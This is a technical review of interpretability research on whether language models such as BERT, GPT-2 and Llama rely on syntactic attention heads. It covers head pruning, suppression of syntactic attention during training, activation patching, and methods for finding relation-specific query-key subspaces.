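The probe keeps about 95% of its English score for BERT, so it can't depend much on plausible combinations of words. It may still depend on individual words, because each replacement comes from the same grammatical context. If "pasta" is usually an object in the treebank, it will usually replace another object. When Arps and colleagues matched only the part of speech, the probe did worse, but those sentences are also more likely to be ungrammatical.

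Neither study examined attention weights, and their nonsense sentences keep every word in its original position. A probe that detected only distance would score the same on "The drosk blicks plem trast" as on the original sentence.

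## Does the model use its syntactic attention heads?

To test whether a model relies on its syntactic attention heads, researchers have to change the model. The quickest way is to remove attention heads after training. Training a new model in which syntactic heads can't form takes much longer but gives better evidence.

### Removing attention heads from trained models

The models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* translate from English into Russian, German or French. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 48 attention heads. The researchers first sorted these heads by function. A head counts as positional if its largest weight goes to the same relative position, such as the next word, at least 90% of the time. It counts as syntactic if it finds a relation at least 10% more accurately than the positional baseline.

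The table shows how accurately the best attention head in each of two English-to-Russian models links dependents to their governors. One model was trained on WMT, a standard collection of translated text, and the other on film subtitles. An automatic parser provided the correct answers.

| Relation | WMT (%) | Baseline (%) | Subtitles (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
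| Direct object | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Adjectival modifier | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adverbial modifier | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

The criterion is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the difference in accuracy is relative or in percentage points. For adverbs in WMT, the best attention head is 13% more accurate than the baseline in relative terms, but only six percentage points more accurate. Subjects and objects meet the criterion on either reading.

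To learn which attention heads the model needs, the researchers multiplied the output of each one by a gate $g_i$, which removes the head when it is 0. Ideally, training would penalise the number of open gates, but a count changes in jumps, so training by gradients can't reduce it directly. They therefore made the gates random during training, each with a learned probability of being exactly 0, and penalised the expected number of open gates:

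$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{48} \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

If three gates have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being closed, the penalty is 1.5λ. A larger λ removes more attention heads. The researchers started from a trained model and froze the part that produces the translation, so that it couldn't compensate for the missing heads. By the end of training, nearly every gate was either fully open or fully closed.

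With only 10 of its 48 encoder heads, the WMT model stayed within 0.15 points of its original BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The subtitle model lost 0.25 points with four heads. The specialised heads were removed last. When 17 heads remained, each function the researchers had identified still had at least one head performing it.

This suggests that syntactic attention is useful for translation, since training preserved it while the penalty eliminated most attention heads. But the surviving heads continued to learn during pruning, and some positional heads began to track syntactic relations as well, so the result doesn't show how much the original model relied on its specialised heads. Subtitles average 8 tokens per sentence, compared with 24 in WMT, so the subtitle result also suggests that short sentences need little specialised attention.

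Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove a large proportion of attention heads at test time without a significant loss of performance, and could even reduce some layers to a single head. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) called the single-head finding an "oracle" result because it depends on knowing which head to keep. Like Kovaleva and colleagues' experiments on fine-tuned BERT, these experiments measure how performance changes when heads are removed, but they don't test whether it depends on a particular syntactic relation.

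In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox switched off one attention head at a time in five GPT-2 and Pythia models. They kept the other heads' attention weights the same as in a normal run, so the removal couldn't change where later heads attended. They then measured how well the model's word probabilities predicted human reading times. They expected removing specialised heads to improve this fit, because in most of their data the fit peaked at about the time these heads emerged in training and then declined.

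The paper computed 200 correlations between an attention head's degree of specialisation and the effect of removing it, half for syntactic attention and half for copying from earlier text. It reports that none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This seems inconsistent with one of its correlations for copying, which is 0.7 across 48 attention heads and should easily pass. For syntax, the null result is weak evidence either way. The GPT-2 models had at most 16 attention heads, so only a correlation of about 0.8 or more could have passed. A model could also depend on syntactic attention for grammar without any effect on how well it predicts reading times.

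### Training BERT without syntactic attention

Removing an attention head can also make it seem more important than it is. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) points out that a pattern might form early in training and later stop being useful. If the rest of the network has adapted to the pattern's output, removing it could still do damage. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training.

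They first trained BERT-base normally from three random starts and tracked its syntactic attention structure, the tendency to have attention heads that link grammatically related words. They measured this with a single UAS, computed using the best attention head for each relation. They also tested the model on BLiMP, the set of paired acceptable and unacceptable sentences, by checking which sentence in each pair it gave a higher probability.

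The model's error in filling in blanks, its loss, fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of this drop, the UAS shot up and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began its own climb soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling. To date these changes, Chen and colleagues looked for the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

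Suppose the UAS is 12% at step 15,000, 14% at step 20,000 and 38% at step 25,000. With Δ = 5,000, the value at step 20,000 is the 24-point gain after that step minus the 2-point gain before it, which is 22. The break is the step where this value is largest.

Syntactic attention thus comes before grammatical ability, but both could result from something else that the model learns at that stage. To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises or rewards attention between related words:

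$$L = L_{\text{blanks}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\in D} s_{ij}$$

$$s_{ij} = \max_k \alpha^k_{ij} + \max_k \alpha^k_{ji}$$

$L_{\text{blanks}}$ is the ordinary loss for filling in blanks, and $D$ is the set of links an automatic parser finds, each between a governor $i$ and a dependent $j$. For each link, $s_{ij}$ is the largest weight from $i$ to $j$ across the 144 attention heads $k$, plus the largest weight from $j$ to $i$. A positive λ suppresses these weights and a negative λ promotes them.

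If the weights in the matrix from the first section are the largest in the model, then in "chefs cook pasta" the link between "cook" and "chefs" contributes 0.212 + 0.665 = 0.877, and the link between "cook" and "pasta" contributes 0.576 + 0.844 = 1.420. With λ = 0.001, the value Chen and colleagues used for suppression in their staged experiments, the penalty for the sentence is 0.0023. This is tiny, but their inputs had 512 tokens. At the same average per link, an input with 400 links would have a penalty of 0.46, which is substantial next to a normal loss of about 1.8.

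They compared normal training with constant suppression, constant promotion, and suppression for only the first 3,000 steps. They fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. All figures are averages over three runs, and a lower loss is better.

| Training | Steps | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100,000 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 100,000 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
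| Suppressed throughout | 100,000 | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 100,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Normal | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 300,000 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 300,000 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

(The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but 256 inputs of 512 tokens per step make 13 billion.)

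Constant suppression lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points at 100,000 steps and 13 points at 300,000. Grammatical ability seems to depend specifically on attention between related words. The suppressed model's loss also rose, but a general decline in ability is a less likely explanation for the drop. The promoted model's loss and GLUE score were much worse than the suppressed model's, yet its BLiMP accuracy was as good as normal. Promotion barely raised BLiMP accuracy, so strengthening this attention beyond its normal level adds little.

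The evidence is limited because, with three runs per condition, both drops in BLiMP accuracy are only about two standard errors. The suppressed model also scored above the 0.50 expected from guessing, so it kept some grammatical ability.

Suppression for the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage had disappeared by 300,000. Chen and colleagues attribute the early benefit to competition between two strategies. Under constant suppression, the loss began to fall rapidly at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in normal training. At about that time, the model got better at filling in blanks when it had a longer stretch of text. They infer that the model was learning to use the general content of a passage instead of nearby syntax.

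Models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty in the middle of this transition. After longer suppression, the usual jump in UAS never came, even once the penalty was gone. Brief suppression made the jump earlier and larger.

### What the penalty removes

Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT needs syntactic attention structure to develop its grammatical capabilities. But the penalty applies to any strong attention between related words, whatever the reason for it. Because $s_{ij}$ takes the maximum over all attention heads, the penalty stays high unless all 144 heads avoid large weights between related words. The penalty therefore removes specialist heads, but it also blocks the most direct route for any information to pass between those words.

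The penalty also affects positional attention heads. About half of all pairs of neighbouring words in the Penn Treebank are grammatically linked, so an attention head that always gave 0.9 of its weight to the next word would be penalised on roughly every second word, although it tracks no grammatical relation. Chen and colleagues found that nearby words no longer received most of the attention in the suppressed model, which fits this concern. The drop in BLiMP accuracy could partly come from the model losing track of word order.

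They acknowledge that the real cause might be something closely associated with syntactic attention. But they note that grammatical ability always began to rise after syntactic attention did, even when they changed when syntactic attention rose. A stricter test, which they don't report, would penalise attention between unrelated words at the same distances and check whether BLiMP accuracy falls as much.

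The suppression result does extend to another kind of model. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* applies a similar penalty to a two-layer, left-to-right GPT-2 model. With λ = 0.001, the UAS rose briefly and then sank almost to zero. With λ = 0.01, it hardly rose at all. BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger one, as one would expect if attention between related words helps with grammar. But the experiment can't separate syntax from word distance any better than the original. Although the suppressed models were worse at grammar, they tended to predict human reading times better than the normal one.

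### Comparing models with more and less readable syntax

Chen and colleagues compared 25 published BERT models that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. UAS was unrelated to either BLiMP accuracy or the loss, though one might expect models with more syntactic attention to be better at grammar if such attention produces grammatical ability. The reported $R^2$ values, −317 for BLiMP and −2,821 for the loss, are odd, since an ordinary regression can't produce a negative $R^2$ on the data used to fit it.

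The lack of correlation undermines the idea that the amount of syntactic attention determines a model's ability. It is weaker evidence that syntactic attention is unnecessary, because the normal models developed some during training, and having more might not matter above a certain level. Chen and colleagues suggest such a threshold because the promoted models' BLiMP accuracy began to climb before their UAS had levelled off.

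In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared a broader set of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and RoBERTa. They measured how well syntax could be read from word vectors instead of attention weights, using the structural probe, a variant of it, and a probe that predicts each word's governor. They then tested whether a model's probe score on the acceptable BLiMP sentences predicted its BLiMP accuracy.

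No probe's score was significantly related to overall BLiMP accuracy. For the structural probe, a 10-point increase in UUAS was associated with only a 1.3-point increase in BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.12). For the governor probe, the slope was zero. Of BLiMP's 13 groups of phenomena, only agreement between pronouns such as "themselves" and the words they refer to showed a significant relation, and only with the first two probes.

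Even this may be a coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover how similar two words' GloVe vectors are, which should be unrelated to sentence structure. The probe's score still predicted how well models handle irregular word forms.

The researchers also looked at individual sentences, because an average over a whole parse tree could hide the one link that matters. For example, to choose between "the chefs cook" and "the chefs cooks", a model should need the link between subject and verb. On four difficult BLiMP tests, they checked whether the structural probe found the crucial link in the same cases in which the model preferred the acceptable sentence. In three of the four tests, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated outcomes, each positive half the time, would match in 50% of cases.

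These results are a serious problem for treating probe accuracy as a measure of grammatical ability. But the 32 models also differ in size, architecture and training text, any of which could hide a relation between the two. Three are versions of ELECTRA that learned to detect replaced words rather than assign probabilities to words, so their BLiMP scores may be a poor measure of their grammatical ability. The results also don't show that models ignore the syntax in their vectors, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't alter any vectors to test whether predictions depend on that syntax.

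### Word order in translation

*Separating Syntax from Language* does alter the internal values of recent models. It uses activation patching, which involves running a model on two prompts and copying some values from one run into the other. In one example, the first prompt is a request to translate "I saw the green car" into French, and it ends after "J'ai vu la". The noun comes before the adjective here in French, so the next word should be "voiture". The second prompt is a request to translate "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, and it ends just before the adjective "rode".

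The researchers copied one layer at a time from the Dutch run into the French run. The next word then showed how much had carried over. In Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, the most probable word changed as follows:

| Layer copied | Most probable next word | Carried over from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | "voiture" (car, French) | nothing |
| From layer 14 | "verte" (green, French) | word order |
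| From layer 17 | "groene" (green, Dutch) | word order and language |
| From layer 19 | "rode" (red, Dutch) | word order, language and meaning |

"Verte" is the informative case because the model has adopted Dutch word order while still writing French about a green car. The average effect is modest. For noun phrases, copying the best layer raised the probability of words like "verte" by 0.09 in Llama 3, 0.10 in Aya Expanse and 0.02 in mGPT.

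The researchers then copied individual attention heads within the layer where word order switched. For each head, they divided the resulting probability of a word by its average over all the heads in that layer. If copying one head gives "verte" a probability of 0.08 and the average is 0.02, the ratio is 4. The heads that stood out in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse had ratios of up to about 3 to 5. Because the ratio only compares heads with one another, a head with a high ratio may still have a small effect on the translation.

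To separate word order from language, the researchers also tested replacing the attention head's output with its average output during translation into another language. For noun phrases, this changed the model's choice between noun and adjective more when the other language used a different word order, and it had little effect on which language the model wrote. But the average outputs for languages with the same word order were not especially similar. The researchers therefore call the head's role "functional rather than geometric", meaning that it affects word order without having a common direction for each order.

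This is direct evidence that individual attention heads can influence a grammatical choice. It doesn't show that they do so by linking governors to dependents, because the researchers copied the heads' outputs and didn't test whether the heads' attention weights follow syntactic relations. Choosing whether a noun or an adjective comes next may require only a general signal about the target language's word order.

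### Attention units and feed-forward units

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven language models for the units that respond to each of BLiMP's 67 phenomena. A unit here is a single number in a model's vectors, much smaller than an attention head. For each phenomenon, they compared the size of every unit's value at the last token of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, then selected the 1% of units whose values were most reliably larger for the acceptable ones.

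Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek. The effect specific to grammar was much smaller when each unit's value was replaced with an average value instead of zero. Accuracy then fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones.

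Kryvosheieva and colleagues then searched the outputs of the attention and feed-forward stages separately. Agreement, as in "the chefs cook", mostly involved feed-forward units. Attention units were more prominent in three other groups of phenomena:

- words such as "ever", which usually need a negative or similar context, as in "nobody has ever cooked pasta"
- limits on what pronouns such as "himself" can refer to
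- questions and clauses in which a word appears away from its usual position, as "what" does in "what the chef cooked"

The researchers suggest that feed-forward units tend to handle local relations, while attention handles distant ones. This is plausible, but the breakdown only shows which units respond. The disabling experiment used units from the combined output of each layer, so it didn't test the two kinds separately.

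Despite this pattern, detecting an agreement error still requires attention. A feed-forward stage works on one token at a time, so it can detect that "chefs" and "cooks" don't match only after attention has moved information about one word to the other's position, or about both to a later token. The units that respond most strongly to an agreement error may therefore come after the attention heads that made the comparison possible.

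## Are there relation-specific subspaces inside an attention head?

Switching off an attention head can show that a model's performance depends on it, but doesn't explain why the head's weights link one word to another. Two words can get the same weight because they are a verb and its object or because they are next to each other. If grammatical relations have their own subspaces in the query-key space, one could split an attention score into an "object" part and a "nearby word" part. Researchers have made such splits for meaning and for order in a list, but apparently not yet for dependency relations.

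### The score as a bilinear form

An attention head's query is a matrix $W_Q$ times one word vector, and its key is a matrix $W_K$ times another. The score for the two words, their dot product, is therefore

$$q_i\cdot k_j = (W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j) = h_i^\top B\,h_j, \qquad B = W_Q^\top W_K$$

If we ignore the constants that BERT adds to its queries and keys, the attention score between two words is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each word vector. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, point out that the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, affect the scores only through their product. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so the individual coordinates of a query have no fixed meaning.

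In BERT-base, $B$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have only 64 rows each. An attention head can therefore use at most 64 directions of a word vector to form a query and at most 64 to form a key. According to *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025), this means a head can't compute the dot product of two full word vectors. The limit can also hurt performance. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) reports that BERT-large got worse with more than eight attention heads per layer, which gives each head fewer than 128 dimensions.

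A singular value decomposition splits $B$ into at most 64 simple parts:

$$B = \sum_{r=1}^{64} \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top, \qquad h_i^\top B\, h_j = \sum_{r=1}^{64} \sigma_r\,(u_r\cdot h_i)(v_r\cdot h_j)$$

Each part pairs a direction $u_r$ on the query side with a direction $v_r$ on the key side, and $\sigma_r$ is the strength of the pair. A part adds to the score when the first word's vector has a large component along $u_r$ and the second word's has one along $v_r$. A few of these pairs could be enough to encode a relation.

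Suppose an attention head has two pairs of directions, both with strength 1. Pair 1 matches objects with verbs, and pair 2 matches words with their neighbours. In "cook fresh pasta", let "pasta" have query-side values of 2 and 1:

| Possible target of "pasta" | Key-side values | From pair 1 | From pair 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cook" | 3 and 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| "fresh" | 0 and 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 6 |

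"Cook" and "fresh" get the same attention weight, but only the weight on "cook" comes from the object relation. An attention probe takes only the final weights as input, so it can't distinguish the two cases from this head alone.

These directions also differ from the subspace that a structural probe finds in the word vectors. Researchers train the probe's matrix, whereas $B$ is part of BERT's own computation. But a singular value decomposition doesn't take grammar into account. It ranks pairs of directions by how strongly $B$ responds along them, even if few real word vectors lie there. A relation could be spread over many pairs, or share a pair with other relations.

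Training may also limit how well a bilinear form can represent the direction of a relation. Saponati and colleagues prove that training a model to fill in blanks using context from both sides pushes $B$ towards symmetry, and they find that BERT-type models have more symmetric matrices than left-to-right models. If $B$ were perfectly symmetric, the score from "pasta" to "cook" would equal the score from "cook" to "pasta". Linking objects to verbs would then take two parts, one for each direction. The attention weights could still differ, because the softmax normalizes each word's row separately. The published symmetry scores are medians over layers, so an individual specialist head could be much less symmetric.

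### "Attention-detectable" relations

Marcolli, Berwick and Chomsky (2023), in *Syntax-Semantics Interface*, give a formal definition of what it means for attention to reveal a syntactic relation. They want to show that models like BERT are compatible with generative grammar, the theory of syntax that Chomsky founded. Their definition uses a function $h$ that picks one word from each tree $T$, such as its main verb. A relation $\rho$ is exactly "attention-detectable" if there are query and key matrices and a function $h$ such that, for every tree that $h$ covers,

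$$\rho_T\big(h(T),\, \ell_{\max}\big) = 1$$

Here $\ell_{\max}$ is the word that gets the largest attention weight from $h(T)$, and $\rho_T$ is 1 if the two words stand in the relation. A relation is approximately attention-detectable if this holds for nearly all trees in a large collection.

The definition requires only that suitable matrices exist, not that BERT has learned them or that the relation occupies a small subspace. It also applies to only one word per tree, so attention could miss most instances of a relation in a long sentence and still satisfy it.

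The function $h$ can also supply much of the syntactic information. In Marcolli and colleagues' model, each word has one fixed vector and a sentence is an unordered set of words, so "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same attention weights. If $h$ picks "chased", the largest weight from "chased" falls on the same word in both sentences, even though their objects differ. If $h$ picks the object, the largest weight only has to fall on the verb, but $h$ has already used the tree to identify the object.

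### Contrastive covariance

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for feature subspaces in trained attention heads. Two of the four researchers, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, also worked on Coenen et al. (2019), which introduced the attention probe.

Their method compares two sets of keys for the same queries. In the positive set, the key matches the query on the feature of interest. In the negative set, it doesn't, but everything else stays the same. For each set, they multiply every number in the query by every number in the key and average the resulting tables:

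$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

Take an attention head with two dimensions and words with two features, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 or −1. Let queries be $(2a, b)$ and keys be $(a, b)$. To isolate $a$, the positive keys have the same $a$ as the query and the negative keys have the opposite $a$. In this example, $b$ matches in both sets. For a query of (2, 1), the positive key is (1, 1) and the negative key is (−1, 1), so the two tables are

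$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging over all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ removes the entries that mix the two features:

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The contribution of $b$ cancels, leaving a rank-1 matrix whose only direction is the first coordinate, on both the query and the key side. Its diagonal sums to 4, the average difference in score between matching keys (3) and non-matching keys (−1).

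In real data, noise makes singular values that would otherwise be zero slightly positive. Lee and colleagues therefore take the singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ and define the rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of their squares. A matrix with singular values of 4 and 0.3 would count as rank 1, because $4^2 = 16$ is 99.4% of $4^2 + 0.3^2 = 16.09$.

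To test whether an attention head uses a relation-specific subspace, researchers swap two keys' coordinates within it and leave their other coordinates unchanged. Suppose the subspace is the first coordinate, and the query (2, 1) gives scores of 3 for the key (1, 1) and −3 for the key (−1, −1). Swapping the keys' first coordinates changes the scores to −1 and 1, so the second key now has the higher score. The gap shrinks from 6 to 2 because the second coordinate still adds more to the first key's score.

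Lee and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial task with known answers. A single attention head received 16 items, each with one of ten labels and its own values for two hidden features. A separate vector encoded one item's feature values in a different way, and the head had to find that item and output its label. The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions, and the researchers varied how many dimensions each feature had.

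The method recovered the right number of dimensions for both features as long as the attention head had enough dimensions for both. Swapping both features' coordinates moved all the attention to the other item, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. When the features had more dimensions in total than the head, the head stored them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, and the method no longer recovered their sizes. This could be a problem in BERT, since a 64-dimensional head may well compare more features than it can store in separate directions.

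### Categories, order and identity in Llama

Lee and colleagues then studied two language models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one experiment, the prompt listed items from several categories and then asked for one category, such as fruits. Certain attention heads attend to the items in that category. In the other, the prompt listed objects and their boxes, as in "The apple is in Box O. The banana is in Box Z", and asked where one of the objects was. A model can find the right box by the object's place in the list or by its identity. The sizes below are for Llama.

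| Feature | Positive keys | Negative keys | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | items in the requested category | other items | 1 for each category |
| Order | box in the same place in the list as the requested object | other boxes | usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity | box of the requested object | box of the object requested in an altered prompt | usually 9 or 10 |

Swapping coordinates in the combined subspace of five categories moved attention from one category to another, such as from fruits to animals. This worked far better than swapping five random dimensions but didn't move all the attention, so these attention heads must also use other features. For the boxes, swapping order or identity moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping in random subspaces had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues got similar results with swaps on Qwen.

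The single dimension per category is less informative than it looks. Within one category, every prompt asks for the same thing, so the queries should be much alike. If they vary independently of the keys, then

$$\Delta C = \bar q\,(\bar k^{+} - \bar k^{-})^\top$$

where $\bar q$ is the average query and $\bar k^{+}$ and $\bar k^{-}$ are the average positive and negative keys. A matrix of this form always has rank 1, however the model represents the category. The result for order is better evidence of a compact code, since the queries there cover nine positions in the list but differ along only two or three dimensions.

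Random subspaces are also an easy baseline to beat. Lee and colleagues found that order lies in the first few principal components of the queries and keys, the directions along which they vary most. Swapping coordinates in these components changes a key far more than swapping a few random ones. A stricter test would swap coordinates along other directions with equally large variation.

Researchers can also use the subspaces to divide an attention score into parts. In one example, Lee and colleagues split each box's score into an order part, an identity part and a remainder. Identity contributed more than order, and each part also added something to a wrong box's score, which the final weights could have hidden. If two subspaces overlap, the split depends on which one is removed first.

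The biggest limitation is that the researcher has to choose the feature beforehand. The method can measure a subspace for "object of this verb", but it can't show whether the attention head tracks something broader. Even in the artificial task, heads with enough room split each feature into smaller independent parts, so a feature the researcher defines may not be one the model uses as a unit.

### How the method would apply to verbs and objects in BERT

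None of these features is a dependency relation, and no published study seems to have applied contrastive covariance to one, in BERT or elsewhere. The experiment would be fairly simple, and head 8-10, which usually links objects to their verbs, is the obvious one to test. For each object in a treebank, one would take its query and the keys of two verbs in the sentence, the one that governs it and another. Subtracting the average query-key outer product for the other verbs from the average for the governing verbs would give a 64 × 64 matrix, whose main directions would be the candidate subspace for objects. If the head uses this subspace, swapping the two verbs' coordinates within it in new sentences should move the object's attention to the wrong verb.

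As with attention probes, the comparison would have to control for distance. One way is to balance sentences like "the chef who cooks likes pasta", in which the verb closer to "pasta" ("likes") governs it, with sentences like "the chef cooked freshly made pasta", in which the farther verb ("cooked") does.

Even clear evidence of a relation-specific subspace might explain only part of what the attention head does. In "chefs cook pasta and bake bread", "pasta" and "bread" are both objects, and "cook" and "bake" both take objects. A pair of directions that only matched objects with such verbs would give "bread" the same score for "cook" and "bake". To score "bake" higher, the head must also use information that links each noun to its own verb, such as the distance between them, their clause, or the fact that people often bake bread. Controlling for distance might therefore remove some of the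 information that BERT uses to find objects.

There is better evidence for a grammatical subspace on the value side of an attention head. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how the left-to-right model Pythia-1b makes verbs agree with their subjects. After openings such as "The key to the cabinet", the model's log probability for the right verb form was on average 3.48 higher than for the wrong one. Replacing one attention head's output with its average cut this gap by 67%, to 1.15. Replacing only one direction in the head's 256-dimensional value space cut the gap by 71%, while replacing the other 255 dimensions slightly widened it.

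This direction carries the subject's number to the place where the model predicts the verb. It doesn't explain how the attention head's queries and keys pick out the subject. The search for this direction used sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and a contrast between two values needs only one dimension.

### Methods that need no preset feature

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to start without a list of relations. They are small networks trained to rebuild a model's word vectors as sums of many possible features, of which only a few are active at a time. If $f_a(h)$ is the strength of feature $a$ in a vector and $d_a$ is the feature's direction, the attention score becomes approximately

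$$h_i^\top B\,h_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(h_i)\, f_b(h_j)\; d_a^\top B\, d_b$$

Each term pairs a feature of the query word with a feature of the key word, so researchers can use the largest terms to see which features contribute most to the score. They still have to interpret the features, but only after the method has found them.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was given a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with another "Aunt", and it predicted "Sally" as the next word. In the attention heads that linked the second "Aunt" back to "Sally", part of the attention score came from a general search for names and part from a search for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of about 3% to 10% of the model's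 attention heads, the model predicted other aunts' names. When they kept the remaining heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

Another group of attention heads linked "Sally" to the "Aunt" right before it. Their scores came mostly from first-name features in the query and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. This comes close to a grammatical relation, since "Aunt" modifies "Sally". But Kamath and colleagues didn't analyse the effect of position, so the example doesn't show how these heads would choose between two titles. The method also explains only the scores, not the final weights, which also depend on every other word's score.

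Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turned pairs of query and key features in GPT-2 small into simple rules. An output feature in one first-layer attention head responded to "then" when "If" had appeared earlier. The two words belong to one construction, although a treebank doesn't link them directly. Most output features could be described well with around 100 such rules. The fit was worse in higher layers, which is discouraging for BERT because most of its syntactic specialists are in the middle layers. The test was also lenient, because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from those that didn't activate it at all.

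Some pairs worked against each other. A second key feature could attract more attention than the first and suppress the output, so a large attention weight can also indicate that the head is blocking a response. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents another way to find low-dimensional features that cause attention heads to attend to particular tokens.

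In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each of a model's weight matrices into rank-1 parts, trained so that the model needs only a few of them for any given text. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of query parts and key parts. They applied the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and two of the patterns they describe involve grammar.

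They describe the first as attention to "syntax boundaries". It combines a query part that is nearly always active with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". This could help the model track where clauses and quotations end, but it doesn't link a governor to a dependent.

The second pattern is closer to a dependency relation. A query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and a key part responds to "it". Together they direct attention from the verb back to the pronoun, as in "it is unusual". However, they often do this when the "it" is in an earlier sentence and is unrelated to the verb. The pair therefore seems to match kinds of words whether or not they are grammatically related. The model is much smaller than BERT, and the pattern is in one of its early layers, so a larger model might make the distinction.

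Bushnaq and colleagues also question whether an attention head is the right place to look. Most of their query and key parts had some weight in every attention head of a layer, and removing one query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that dozens of attention components can contribute to a single link between features. If BERT is organised this way, the subspace for a relation may span several attention heads, and a search inside one of them would find only part of it.

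### Comparing subspaces across attention heads

The projection kernel measures how much the subspaces of two attention heads overlap. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use it to compare the 64 directions that one attention head reads or writes with the 64 of another. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the kernel is

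$$PK = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The angles $\theta_i$ come from matching the directions of the two subspaces as closely as possible, one pair at a time. The kernel is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 64 if they are identical. Two planes in ordinary space that share one line and otherwise meet at 60° have a kernel of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

Random subspaces also overlap. In a model with 768-dimensional word vectors, such as GPT-2 small or BERT-base, two random 64-dimensional subspaces have an expected kernel of 64²/768 ≈ 5.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 by Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula. If two attention heads shared exactly three directions and were otherwise random, the kernel would be about 7.9, so even a small shared subspace could stand out. But Yamagiwa and colleagues caution against using this random baseline for significance tests,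 because even the least related kinds of trained weights don't follow it exactly.

They tested the kernel on attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had linked to the task of completing sentences such as "Ann and Bob sat down, and Bob passed the pasta to", where the answer is "Ann". The kernel identified these heads better than an older measure based on the size of the weights, with an average score of 0.40 against 0.27, where 1 is perfect. The labels describe each head's role in this task, such as copying a name, not which dependency relation it follows.

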